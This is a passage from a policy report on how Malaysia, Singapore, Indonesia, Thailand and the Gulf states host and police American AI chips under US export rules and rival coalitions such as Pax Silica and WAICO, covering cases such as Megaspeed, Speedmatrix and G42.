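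The boom gives Malaysia reasons to please both Washington and Beijing. The United States was the largest foreign investor in the country in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit across all industries. China and Singapore followed with around 38 billion each. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, said that projects might struggle to get funding if they rely mostly on Chinese business or if it is unclear how they would meet the American requirements.

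### From nuclear parts to AI chips

Malaysia's main export control law, the Strategic Trade Act, came out of a nuclear smuggling scandal. In October 2003, inspectors in Italy searched a ship bound for Libya and found parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts for the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who secretly sold nuclear technology. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports at the time. Its parliament passed the act in April 2010, the same month as a nuclear security summit in Washington.

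Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act lets the trade ministry require permits for goods that could help someone build weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Malaysia applied the act to powerful American AI chips in July 2025, after pressure from Washington to stop them from reaching China. A company now needs a permit to export or re-export these chips, or to move them through Malaysia to another country.

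Importing the chips requires no permit, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). This makes the export rule much harder to enforce. A company smuggling 100 servers from Johor to Bangkok will not apply for an export permit. Officials could notice the missing servers if they knew how many the company should have, but without an import permit or a register of chips, they have only customs declarations to go on. Lying in a declaration is a serious offense under a separate customs law, but enforcing that law depends on someone discovering the lie.

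The export rule also does not cover renting, since chips that Speedmatrix runs in Johor for Alibaba never leave Malaysia.

In Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed a trade agreement in which Malaysia promised to cooperate on export controls. The agreement did not make US rules part of Malaysian law. The trade ministry said in November 2026 that Malaysia does not enforce controls that other countries impose unilaterally, although it expects companies in Malaysia to take them into account. Malaysia therefore leaves it to companies to decide how far to follow US rules, and to the United States to punish violations.

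Malaysia's reported membership in WAICO, the China-led coalition, is unconfirmed. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 12 Asian countries among the founders. Xinhua and the Indonesian news agency ANTARA name Indonesia and Laos but not Malaysia, though neither gives a full list.

### Malaysia's response in November 2026

The government's first statements on Speedmatrix were hard to reconcile. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there were no plans to investigate it. If the company had bought chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". The next day the trade ministry said it and the customs department were checking whether Speedmatrix and Megaspeed had sent any of their chips abroad.

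Then, on 14 November, the home minister said that police had been investigating the diversion of AI chips through Malaysia since April 2025. The trade ministry leads the inquiry, which also involves the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The police were looking into diversion in general, while Johari was talking about how one company used its chips inside Malaysia, so the statements do not strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that the government had not decided what it wanted to investigate.

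The trade ministry also denied that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. Officials had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry described the visits as "part of its regular monitoring of the data centre sector" in a statement quoted in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). Malaysian officials therefore already enter data centers, though an ordinary visit would not reveal who is using the chips.

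On 18 November, a day before the US rule took effect, Johari told data center operators to comply with it. The trade ministry planned to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had sent the official requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry had asked the US embassy and trade officials to explain the licensing and the rules on serving third parties.

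Several of the government's measures were still only plans or open inquiries in early December.

| Measure | Date | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Police inquiry into the diversion of chips | April 2025 | Police had sent progress reports to the trade ministry; no reported charges |
| Permit for exporting American AI chips | July 2025 | No reported prosecution or seizure |
| Law to monitor data centers and their chips | 12 November 2026 | Under consideration |
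| Check on re-exports by Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | 13 November 2026 | No reported findings |
| Notice of the US rule to all 117 projects | 18 November 2026 | Planned for when Washington sends the details |
| Advice not to serve the seven blacklisted companies | 24 November 2026 | DayOne is ending Speedmatrix's lease, but probably for other reasons |

The lack of charges after 19 months does not prove that Malaysia is unwilling to act. US officials have also investigated Megaspeed for about two years without saying they can prove diversion. Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants and would need shipping documents before it could proceed.

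Malaysia could investigate without waiting for evidence from Washington. Its customs officials could start with the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments, comparing their own declarations with shipping records to find exporters that mislabeled servers. But many of those shipments may have left before the permit rule began.

The planned monitoring law might fill part of the gap. Companies planning a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips they are bringing in. Officials could then compare the declared number with the servers in the building. However, they would need to keep that number up to date and cover existing data centers too. A chip count alone would not show who was renting the chips.

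### The boxes Nvidia could not check

Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed show the limits of a supplier's checks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in early December 2026 that staff had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion. Under further questioning, he said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let them look at some boxes of chips it had not yet installed. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a "no ship list", according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026).

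Huang has a stake in the matter, since Nvidia profited from the sales, but his account is plausible because it does Nvidia little credit. Nvidia's main power was to stop selling, and it did. Nobody has said publicly what was in the boxes. Nvidia could not make Megaspeed open them, though a Malaysian customs officer might have been able to.

Malaysia has the opposite problem. It can send officials into the building but doesn't know what they should find there. On 30 November Johari asked Nvidia to be more open about who buys its chips, saying Malaysia needed the information to enforce its rules, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). If Nvidia had told the ministry in June 2025 how many chips it had sent and which boxes worried its staff, officials would have known where to look. Malaysia would not have had to join a coalition to receive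 that information.

DayOne's decision to evict Speedmatrix is the clearest case of compliance, but it is weak evidence about Malaysian enforcement. The company hopes to list its shares in the United States and began contacting its lenders on 24 November, shortly after Washington blacklisted Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Malaysia announced its advice to operators on the same day, but DayOne had enough reason to evict Speedmatrix without that advice.

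An eviction also makes Malaysian enforcement more important, because Speedmatrix brought its own servers and would take them with it. If Speedmatrix has filled the 18 megawatts it leased from DayOne with AI chips, it has about 36,000 H100-equivalents there, worth around $1 billion. It could look for another landlord, sell the servers or try to ship them abroad. Shipping them would require a Malaysian permit, and Malaysian customs would be best placed to stop a container without one. A coalition that relied only on pressure from suppliers could therefore push restricted chips out of a known data center and lose track of them.

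### What Anwar accepted

On 1 December Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition requiring American companies to export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States. Malaysia would not accept any condition that kept companies from China or elsewhere from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as a response to the new rule on overseas data centers, but that rule is different from the condition Anwar described.

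The speech therefore doesn't settle whether Malaysia will help keep Chinese customers out of its data centers. It does suggest the principle that a foreign government may set terms for its own companies but not for everyone else's. Anwar said that if China imposed similar conditions on Chinese companies, that would be a matter for those companies. Under that principle, Washington could control what Microsoft does in Johor, but not whether a Malaysian landlord rents data center space to Alibaba. The new US rule covers both cases if American chips are involved.

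Anwar described the position as part of continuing negotiations and had raised it with Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The public refusal may therefore be partly a bargaining position. Anwar also acknowledged that Malaysia depends on American companies, saying "we have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its chip and electronics industries.

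The US rule may reduce the conflict by changing who runs the data centers. American companies do not need the new country license for Malaysia, while Malaysian and Chinese operators do. Anwar mentioned a $15 billion Google project, and more of Malaysia's data center growth may now come from companies like Google. Washington could then give orders directly to more operators in Johor and would need less help from the Malaysian government, though the existing Chinese-linked sites would remain.

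### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

The United States imposed the same license requirement on all four countries, although they have made different choices about the coalitions. It also blacklisted Megaspeed companies in each country.

| Host | Coalition ties | Blacklisted companies | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founding signatory of Pax Silica | Megaspeed International, Apex, Swiftdata | Joint inspection with US officials; criminal charges in server cases |
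| Malaysia | WAICO membership unconfirmed | Speedmatrix, MSFusion | Inquiries and advice to operators; no reported charges |
| Indonesia | Founding member of WAICO | PT Megaspeed International | No reported action |
| Thailand | Not an original signatory of Pax Silica; not named among WAICO's founders | Megaspeed (Thailand) | No reported action |

Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to sign the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, called the country "precisely the kind of 'trusted node'" that Washington wanted (Ang, 2025, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*). Atreyi Kankanhalli, a computing professor at the same university, expected Singapore to be included in US discussions of chip production and to gain some protection from supply shocks and access to the latest AI technology.

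Singapore joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology on 15 November 2026, but four days later its companies needed licenses for advanced chips. The US government cited the risk of diversion, and three of the seven blacklisted companies are in Singapore. The location of suspicious companies apparently mattered more to Washington than the host government's friendliness.

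Membership may still have benefits that outsiders can't see, such as earlier warnings or faster licenses. Singapore also gave up little by joining, because the declarations are not binding. BIS will probably not publish enough about its licensing decisions to show whether applicants from member countries do better.

Singapore has the strongest record of enforcement in the group. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would receive the equipment, some of which had gone to Malaysia. In November 2026 it charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Like Malaysia, Singapore says it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors can still bring fraud charges because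 they only have to prove that someone lied to a supplier, not that anyone broke American law.

Joining Pax Silica does not explain Singapore's enforcement record. The first charges came ten months before Singapore signed the declaration, and the joint inspection of Megaspeed six months before. Singapore already had capable prosecutors and a strong interest in its reputation as a place to do business. The United States may have invited it to join partly because it was already cooperating on enforcement.

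Indonesia joined the other coalition when its economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, signed the WAICO agreement on the orders of President Prabowo Subianto. According to ANTARA, Airlangga said that Indonesia needed to be directly involved in global AI governance and wanted to help close the AI gap between rich and poor countries. These are reasons to want a say in the rules, and they don't suggest that Indonesia expected chips from China, which has few to spare.

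So far Washington does not seem to have penalized Indonesia for joining WAICO, since Indonesia faces the same license requirement as Singapore. That could change if Washington sends the letter that the State Department drafted in August, which would make countries choose between Pax Silica and rival initiatives. Indonesia might then have to leave WAICO before it could join the American coalition. Thailand, which is not a known founder of either coalition, faces the same license requirement.

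Four countries are too few to measure how much membership helps a host, particularly since BIS selected them for their risk. But the comparison shows that neither membership of Pax Silica nor staying out of WAICO was enough to avoid the license requirement. It also shows that a supplier can coordinate a region without a coalition. If Malaysia had been the only country on the list, operators could have ordered their next chips for Batam or Bangkok. Because all four countries face the same requirement, operators gain much less by moving within Southeast Asia.

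### Compliance without enforcement

Most of the changes in Malaysia followed American pressure. The export permit came after requests from Washington, the advice to operators after the US blacklisting, and DayOne acted to protect its lenders' confidence and its access to American investors. None of this required Malaysia to be a member of a coalition. On this evidence, the supplier view is right about companies that expect to keep buying American chips or borrowing from banks that worry about US sanctions.

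That evidence comes from companies that had good reasons to comply publicly. DayOne has lenders to reassure and a share listing to prepare, so its decision became news. A small trading company that repacks servers in a warehouse has neither and would try to avoid attention. Three weeks of public compliance are therefore weak evidence of how many chips are leaving Malaysia unnoticed.

The failures support the host view more strongly. Nobody outside Malaysia could make Megaspeed open its boxes, and no one in the country seems to have had a reliable count of the chips. But coalition membership alone would not have fixed this. Malaysia needed an import register and information from Nvidia, and could have had both without joining Pax Silica. Membership might have made the information easier to exchange, but Singapore and the United States were already cooperating on Megaspeed before the coalition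 existed.

Malaysia's divided interests are harder to fix. A government that wants Chinese investment may sincerely want to stop smuggling, which embarrasses it and breaks its own law, and still see nothing wrong with renting chips to Alibaba. More training or better information would not change that view. A coalition would have to offer Malaysia enough to make up for the lost business, or threaten it with a larger loss.

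The next test comes on 17 February 2027, when operators that already serve Chinese companies above the US limit must have a license. Malaysian law does not appear to require operators without one to stop. If some continue unlicensed, the Malaysian government will have to decide whether to go beyond advice and act against a business that has broken only an American rule.

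## The Gulf states as hosts

Malaysia's data centers filled with American chips before Washington asked for much in return. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had to bargain earlier, because the US already required licenses for advanced chips going to the Gulf when their largest projects began. They also had more to offer, including state money, land, electricity and, in the UAE's case, help in a war. Their deals show what a host can get, and what it has to concede, when it negotiates directly with a chip supplier.

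### What is announced and what is running

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The two countries' presidents unveiled it in May 2025 with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts and a first phase of 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

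G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a report for a Georgetown University research center, G42 reportedly owns and pays for the site, while American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle are expected to run the AI systems.

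*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete by December 2026, though a complete building may still lack chips. At 2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the two buildings could hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2025, Washington approved 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42. Those chips equal roughly 90,000 H100s and would need only about 44 megawatts. G42 has been able to buy more without a license since July 2026, but it is unclear how many it has installed.

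In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. Microsoft runs its Azure cloud in data centers that G42 owns, and the US government approved chips for one of them in September 2024. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE (about 7,000 H100s) and licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s.

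Saudi Arabia works mainly through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Humain announced two large deals in May 2025. The first is with Nvidia, for a planned 500-megawatt cluster that Humain will run itself. The cluster would start with 18,000 GB300 chips, which would use less than 5 percent of that power. The second is with Amazon, for a planned "AI Zone" costing more than $5 billion, where Amazon will run the cloud. Chavez had found no public record of an export license for the Nvidia chips by October 2025, but a month later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for Humain, the same number as for G42.

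Humain also has chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. By the end of August 2026, these chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). There is still no good public estimate of Humain's total computing power. Humain aims to handle 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, far above the 1.6 percent share that Saudi Arabia's announced projects would provide.

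Qatar started later. In December 2025 its state-owned AI company, Qai, and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for data centers in Qatar and abroad. Much less is publicly known about Qatar's chip licenses and working clusters than about those of its neighbors.

| Project | Announced size | Known progress | Who runs the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | First phase under construction | G42 and American companies |
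| Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus | 1 GW | Buildings for 200 MW complete | Mostly American companies |
| Microsoft and G42 | $1.5 billion stake | Running, with about 7,000 H100-equivalents by 2025 and licenses for more | Microsoft |
| Humain and Nvidia | 500 MW | License for up to 35,000 chips | Humain |
| Humain and Amazon | More than $5 billion | Planned | Amazon |
| Qai and Brookfield | $20 billion | No large AI cluster publicly known | Not yet clear |

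### What the UAE gave for its chips

The UAE has made the most detailed bargain. The preliminary agreement of May 2025 would allow up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year into the country. Chavez reports that American companies would get 400,000 of them for their own sites there, and G42 would get the other 100,000. American companies would therefore operate most of the chips on Emirati territory. The licenses were expected to ban Chinese technology and staff, require detailed logs, and allow inspections by US officials.

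In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. In Bernama's *G42 Welcomes US Authorisation To Export Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2025), G42 promised that its infrastructure investments in the United States would "mirror" those in the UAE. G42 lists sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York. The Minnesota site is probably the one in Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026), where G42's subsidiary Core42 has taken 20 megawatts. That is a tenth of the capacity just built in Abu Dhabi, though the UAE can also meet its promise by funding other companies' projects.

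On 10 July 2026 the US government loosened its export rules for the UAE, moving it from a group of countries it considers a missile-technology risk to a more trusted group that includes India, South Korea and several European states. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the rule widens license exceptions for recipients approved by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Press reports often said incorrectly that Emirati buyers no longer needed licenses.

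The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the license requirement for AI chips and exempts a short list of recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, is not on the list, but BIS says it intends to review license applications involving MGX favorably.

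The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. If the companies have not become American by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 did not comment.

TNW argues that American ownership would turn a license into a property right. That seems too strong, because BIS could still change the list, and American companies abroad also need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. But a sale would make the United States, rather than the UAE, G42's home state. The UAE would still be the host, but it would lose much of its authority over its most important operator.

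The table lists the UAE's concessions beside the permissions that came at about the same time. The timing alone does not prove that each concession led to the permission next to it.

| Date | What the UAE or G42 offered | What the United States allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Removal of Huawei equipment, sale of Chinese investments, screening of customers | Chips for a site that Microsoft runs |
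| May 2025 | Investment in American AI infrastructure, security rules compatible with US ones | A plan for up to 500,000 chips a year |
| November 2025 | A pledge to mirror Emirati projects in the United States | 35,000 chips for G42 |
| February 2026 | A system for monitoring G42's clusters | Continued access under the 2025 agreement |
| July 2026 | Military support during the Iran war | No license needed for listed recipients |
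| Reportedly under discussion | American majority ownership of G42 | Access for G42 after April 2027 |

### The November rule in the Gulf

The November 2026 rule on remote access lists five risky hosts, none of them a Gulf state. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also restored license requirements for three existing groups of countries. Saudi Arabia and Qatar belong to one of these groups and appear, with Oman, in a country list from the law firm King & Spalding. Humain therefore still needs a license for its chips. The restored requirements change little in practice because BIS had kept enforcing them after it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

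The UAE has its own license requirement under the July rule, which exempts the approved recipients. Assuming the November rule did not change the list of approved recipients, G42 can import 10,000 chips for Emirati customers without a license, while Humain must apply for one.

The UAE's better status makes chips easier to get, but neither company can freely rent them to Alibaba. Under the July rule, approval does not override US controls on particular uses and users, including the new limit on renting to Chinese companies. G42 would need a license to rent Chinese companies more than about 222 GB300s, if each counts the same as a B300.

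### How the assurances work

G42 began by removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in several Chinese technology companies. Inspectors can check the hardware, and company records can show whether G42 still owns the shares, but personal and intelligence ties are harder to check. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, told Congress in February 2026 that the ties to China had ended "to the best of his knowledge", in TNW's paraphrase.

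Microsoft and G42 then signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Chavez describes it as a contract between the two companies, negotiated with input from both governments. It requires G42 to identify its customers and turn away Chinese ones. G42 has also promised to check its business partners against US blacklists. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, without going to an Emirati court.

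The physical arrangement probably matters more than the contract. G42 provides the building and power, but Microsoft runs the cloud and so controls the customer accounts. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault", an inner area that would separate the most advanced chips and AI models from the rest of the site.

The companies have not published the agreement, and it seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs, not G42's other clusters. Chavez found no similar agreement for Stargate UAE or either of Humain's deals. Stargate UAE falls under a security framework between the two governments, but the Saudi projects were subject only to ordinary export rules, Saudi law and the companies' own checks.

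In February 2026 G42 proposed a system for its own clusters that would let American officials continuously see where advanced US chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. Middle East AI News reports that the system would use cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits. It builds on what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which follows US government computer security standards. Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and said other members of Pax Silica might adopt it.

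Suppose a Hong Kong company rented 2,000 chips in Abu Dhabi through a new firm in Dubai. A location check would show only that the chips had not moved, and an annual audit might come too late. G42's system could show the new account and its rapid growth within days, so an American official could ask who owned the firm. But the official would see only what G42's equipment reported. If someone at G42 recorded the customer as an Emirati bank, the display would look normal, so someone would still have to visit the site, compare the chips with the records and interview the staff.

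It is also unclear how much of the system works. Helberg said in February that G42 had agreed to build it. Two months later the State Department said that the Regulated Technology Environment was operating, but that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the shared display for officials, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

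The July rule made the assurances less certain because it lets G42 receive chips without individual licenses, and its text does not make the monitoring system a condition. A license can require logs and inspections, and BIS can refuse the next one if an operator breaks those terms. The agreement between the two governments may contain such terms, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but Washington's clearest leverage over G42 is now the expiry date in April.

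### Data embassies

Microsoft's right to arbitration in London takes some disputes away from the host's courts. A data embassy goes further by putting data, or a whole site, under another state's law. A country might use one to keep copies of its tax and land records abroad in case of an invasion, without exposing them to the host's police.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 describes three types of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government runs a data center for its own use, much as it would run an embassy. In an extended hub, a company runs the data center under a foreign state's law, with that state's agreement. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' content under the law of an approved foreign state, whose courts can issue orders to the provider.

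The consultation on the draft ended in May 2025, and there is no clear sign that the draft has become law. Since 2018, Bahrain has had a narrower law that allows foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centers to stay under the law of the customer's country.

A hub in Riyadh under US law could help a coalition, because its operator could comply with a US court order without breaking Saudi law. But Saudi Arabia could also approve a hub under Chinese law. The coalition's inspectors would then need permission from both Beijing and Riyadh, unless Saudi Arabia overrode its agreement with China. A hub under Chinese law that used Chinese chips would pose the greatest risk, because US export rules would still apply to American chips.

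These laws mainly determine who can demand or read data, and they were not written to regulate AI training. The host state keeps physical control of the land, the power lines and the roads, and foreign legal status does not protect a building from attack.

### War reaches the data centers

The Iran war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

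In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of what they said was the Stargate UAE site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and was a target. The danger continued into late autumn, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned a new Iranian attack on Bahrain on 17 November.

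Four people told Reuters that the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase would stay where it is, with more protection. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground sites, and might put the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. G42 said that work was going as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

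These changes would make the data centers harder to destroy but also harder to inspect. A single large campus is easy to see from a satellite, and inspectors can count everything in one place. The same chips would be harder to account for if they were spread across ten sites, some of them underground and close to military systems. A coalition that wants to verify how the Gulf uses its chips would then depend more on Emirati cooperation.

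The war also gave the UAE more leverage. Sheikh Tahnoun approached the White House directly after it began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) cites the country's support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, as one reason for the July easing. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. The UAE therefore got better access to chips partly for reasons that had little to do with how it governed AI.

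### The case for relying on the Gulf, and the doubts

The strongest argument for the Gulf states is that they can pay for large data centers and build them quickly. The Carnegie model ranked the UAE ahead of nine other countries mainly because projects there take less time. The UAE's money also supports construction in the United States, so Washington does not simply lose computing power when it exports chips. Chavez adds in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that the deals keep important infrastructure on American rather than Chinese technology. The deals could also become templates for agreements with other hosts if the United States sets clear rules and keeps enough influence to enforce them.

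Supporters can also point out that the UAE has accepted terms that Malaysia has not. It has let an American company run the cloud in Emirati buildings and has offered to show US officials what its own company, G42, does. If G42 finishes the monitoring system and it works, Washington could see who uses the chips before a scandal breaks. A host with a few large operators and a powerful central government can make such changes quickly.

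Critics worry about that same concentration of power. The man who controls G42 also oversees national security, so a promise by the company to protect customers' data may not hold if the state wants the data. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed the Emirati government was using ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, to spy on its users. The app's founders denied it. The July rule lets Emirati government agencies receive AI chips without a license and does not mention surveillance. A coalition could keep Chinese companies out of Abu Dhabi and still supply computing power for uses that many members would reject.

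Critics also doubt that Washington will enforce the terms impartially. MGX paid for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company connected to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule, under which MGX would receive favorable treatment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Democrats in Congress have also questioned a deal in which a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 percent of World Liberty months before the chip approvals.

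Helberg rejected the suggestion that the purchase had won the UAE any technology, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct. Even so, other coalition members have less reason to accept strict rules if they suspect that a host can get an exception by investing with the right people. The appearance of a private bargain would also give a future administration a reason to cancel the deal.

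The danger that the UAE could use its data centers as leverage is real but limited. If American companies installed 400,000 GB300s there in a year, they would have about 1 million H100-equivalents on Emirati territory, only around 2 percent of the world's total in mid-2026. Losing them would seriously hurt OpenAI or Microsoft, but would hurt the American AI industry as a whole much less. The United States could respond by cutting off new chips and software and by freezing Emirati assets in America, which would grow with the matching investments.

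The UAE's best leverage is probably its air bases and its proximity to Iran. An American president who needs Al Dhafra air base during a war may be reluctant to punish G42 for having a suspicious customer. Export law lets Washington cut off the chips, but doing so would risk harming the military alliance.

### Members or customers

Qatar and the UAE both joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Only the UAE got the better export status in July, which suggests that membership was not the deciding factor. Middle East AI News does not list Saudi Arabia among the Gulf members, yet the Saudi company Humain had received approval for as many chips as the UAE's G42 before Qatar or the UAE joined.

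The UAE has tried to be more than a buyer. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, it met separately with eleven other participants, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Its monitoring proposal is the best evidence that a host can help shape a coalition's rules, because an Emirati company drafted a standard that American officials then publicly praised. No other member is publicly known to have adopted the monitoring system. Middle East AI News also credits the UAE with influencing how Pax Silica took shape, but its report draws on Emirati and US government sources.

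The UAE has had much more success negotiating terms for itself. It got G42 onto the approved list, won a promise of favorable treatment for MGX and moved into a more trusted group of countries. But these gains all came through American regulations that the UAE did not vote on. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have less favorable terms and even less visible influence over the rules.

On this evidence, the Gulf states are customers, though the UAE is a privileged one that can negotiate its own terms. It has agreed to screen customers and offered to let US officials monitor G42's chips. This is much of the cooperation a coalition would want from a host, but the UAE has not received a vote in return. Its cooperation has depended on a steady supply of chips and a close military relationship, and might weaken if either did. When G42's approval expires in April 2027, the US commerce secretary will decide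 whether to renew it after consulting two other American officials. The UAE's fellow members of Pax Silica have no formal role in the decision.
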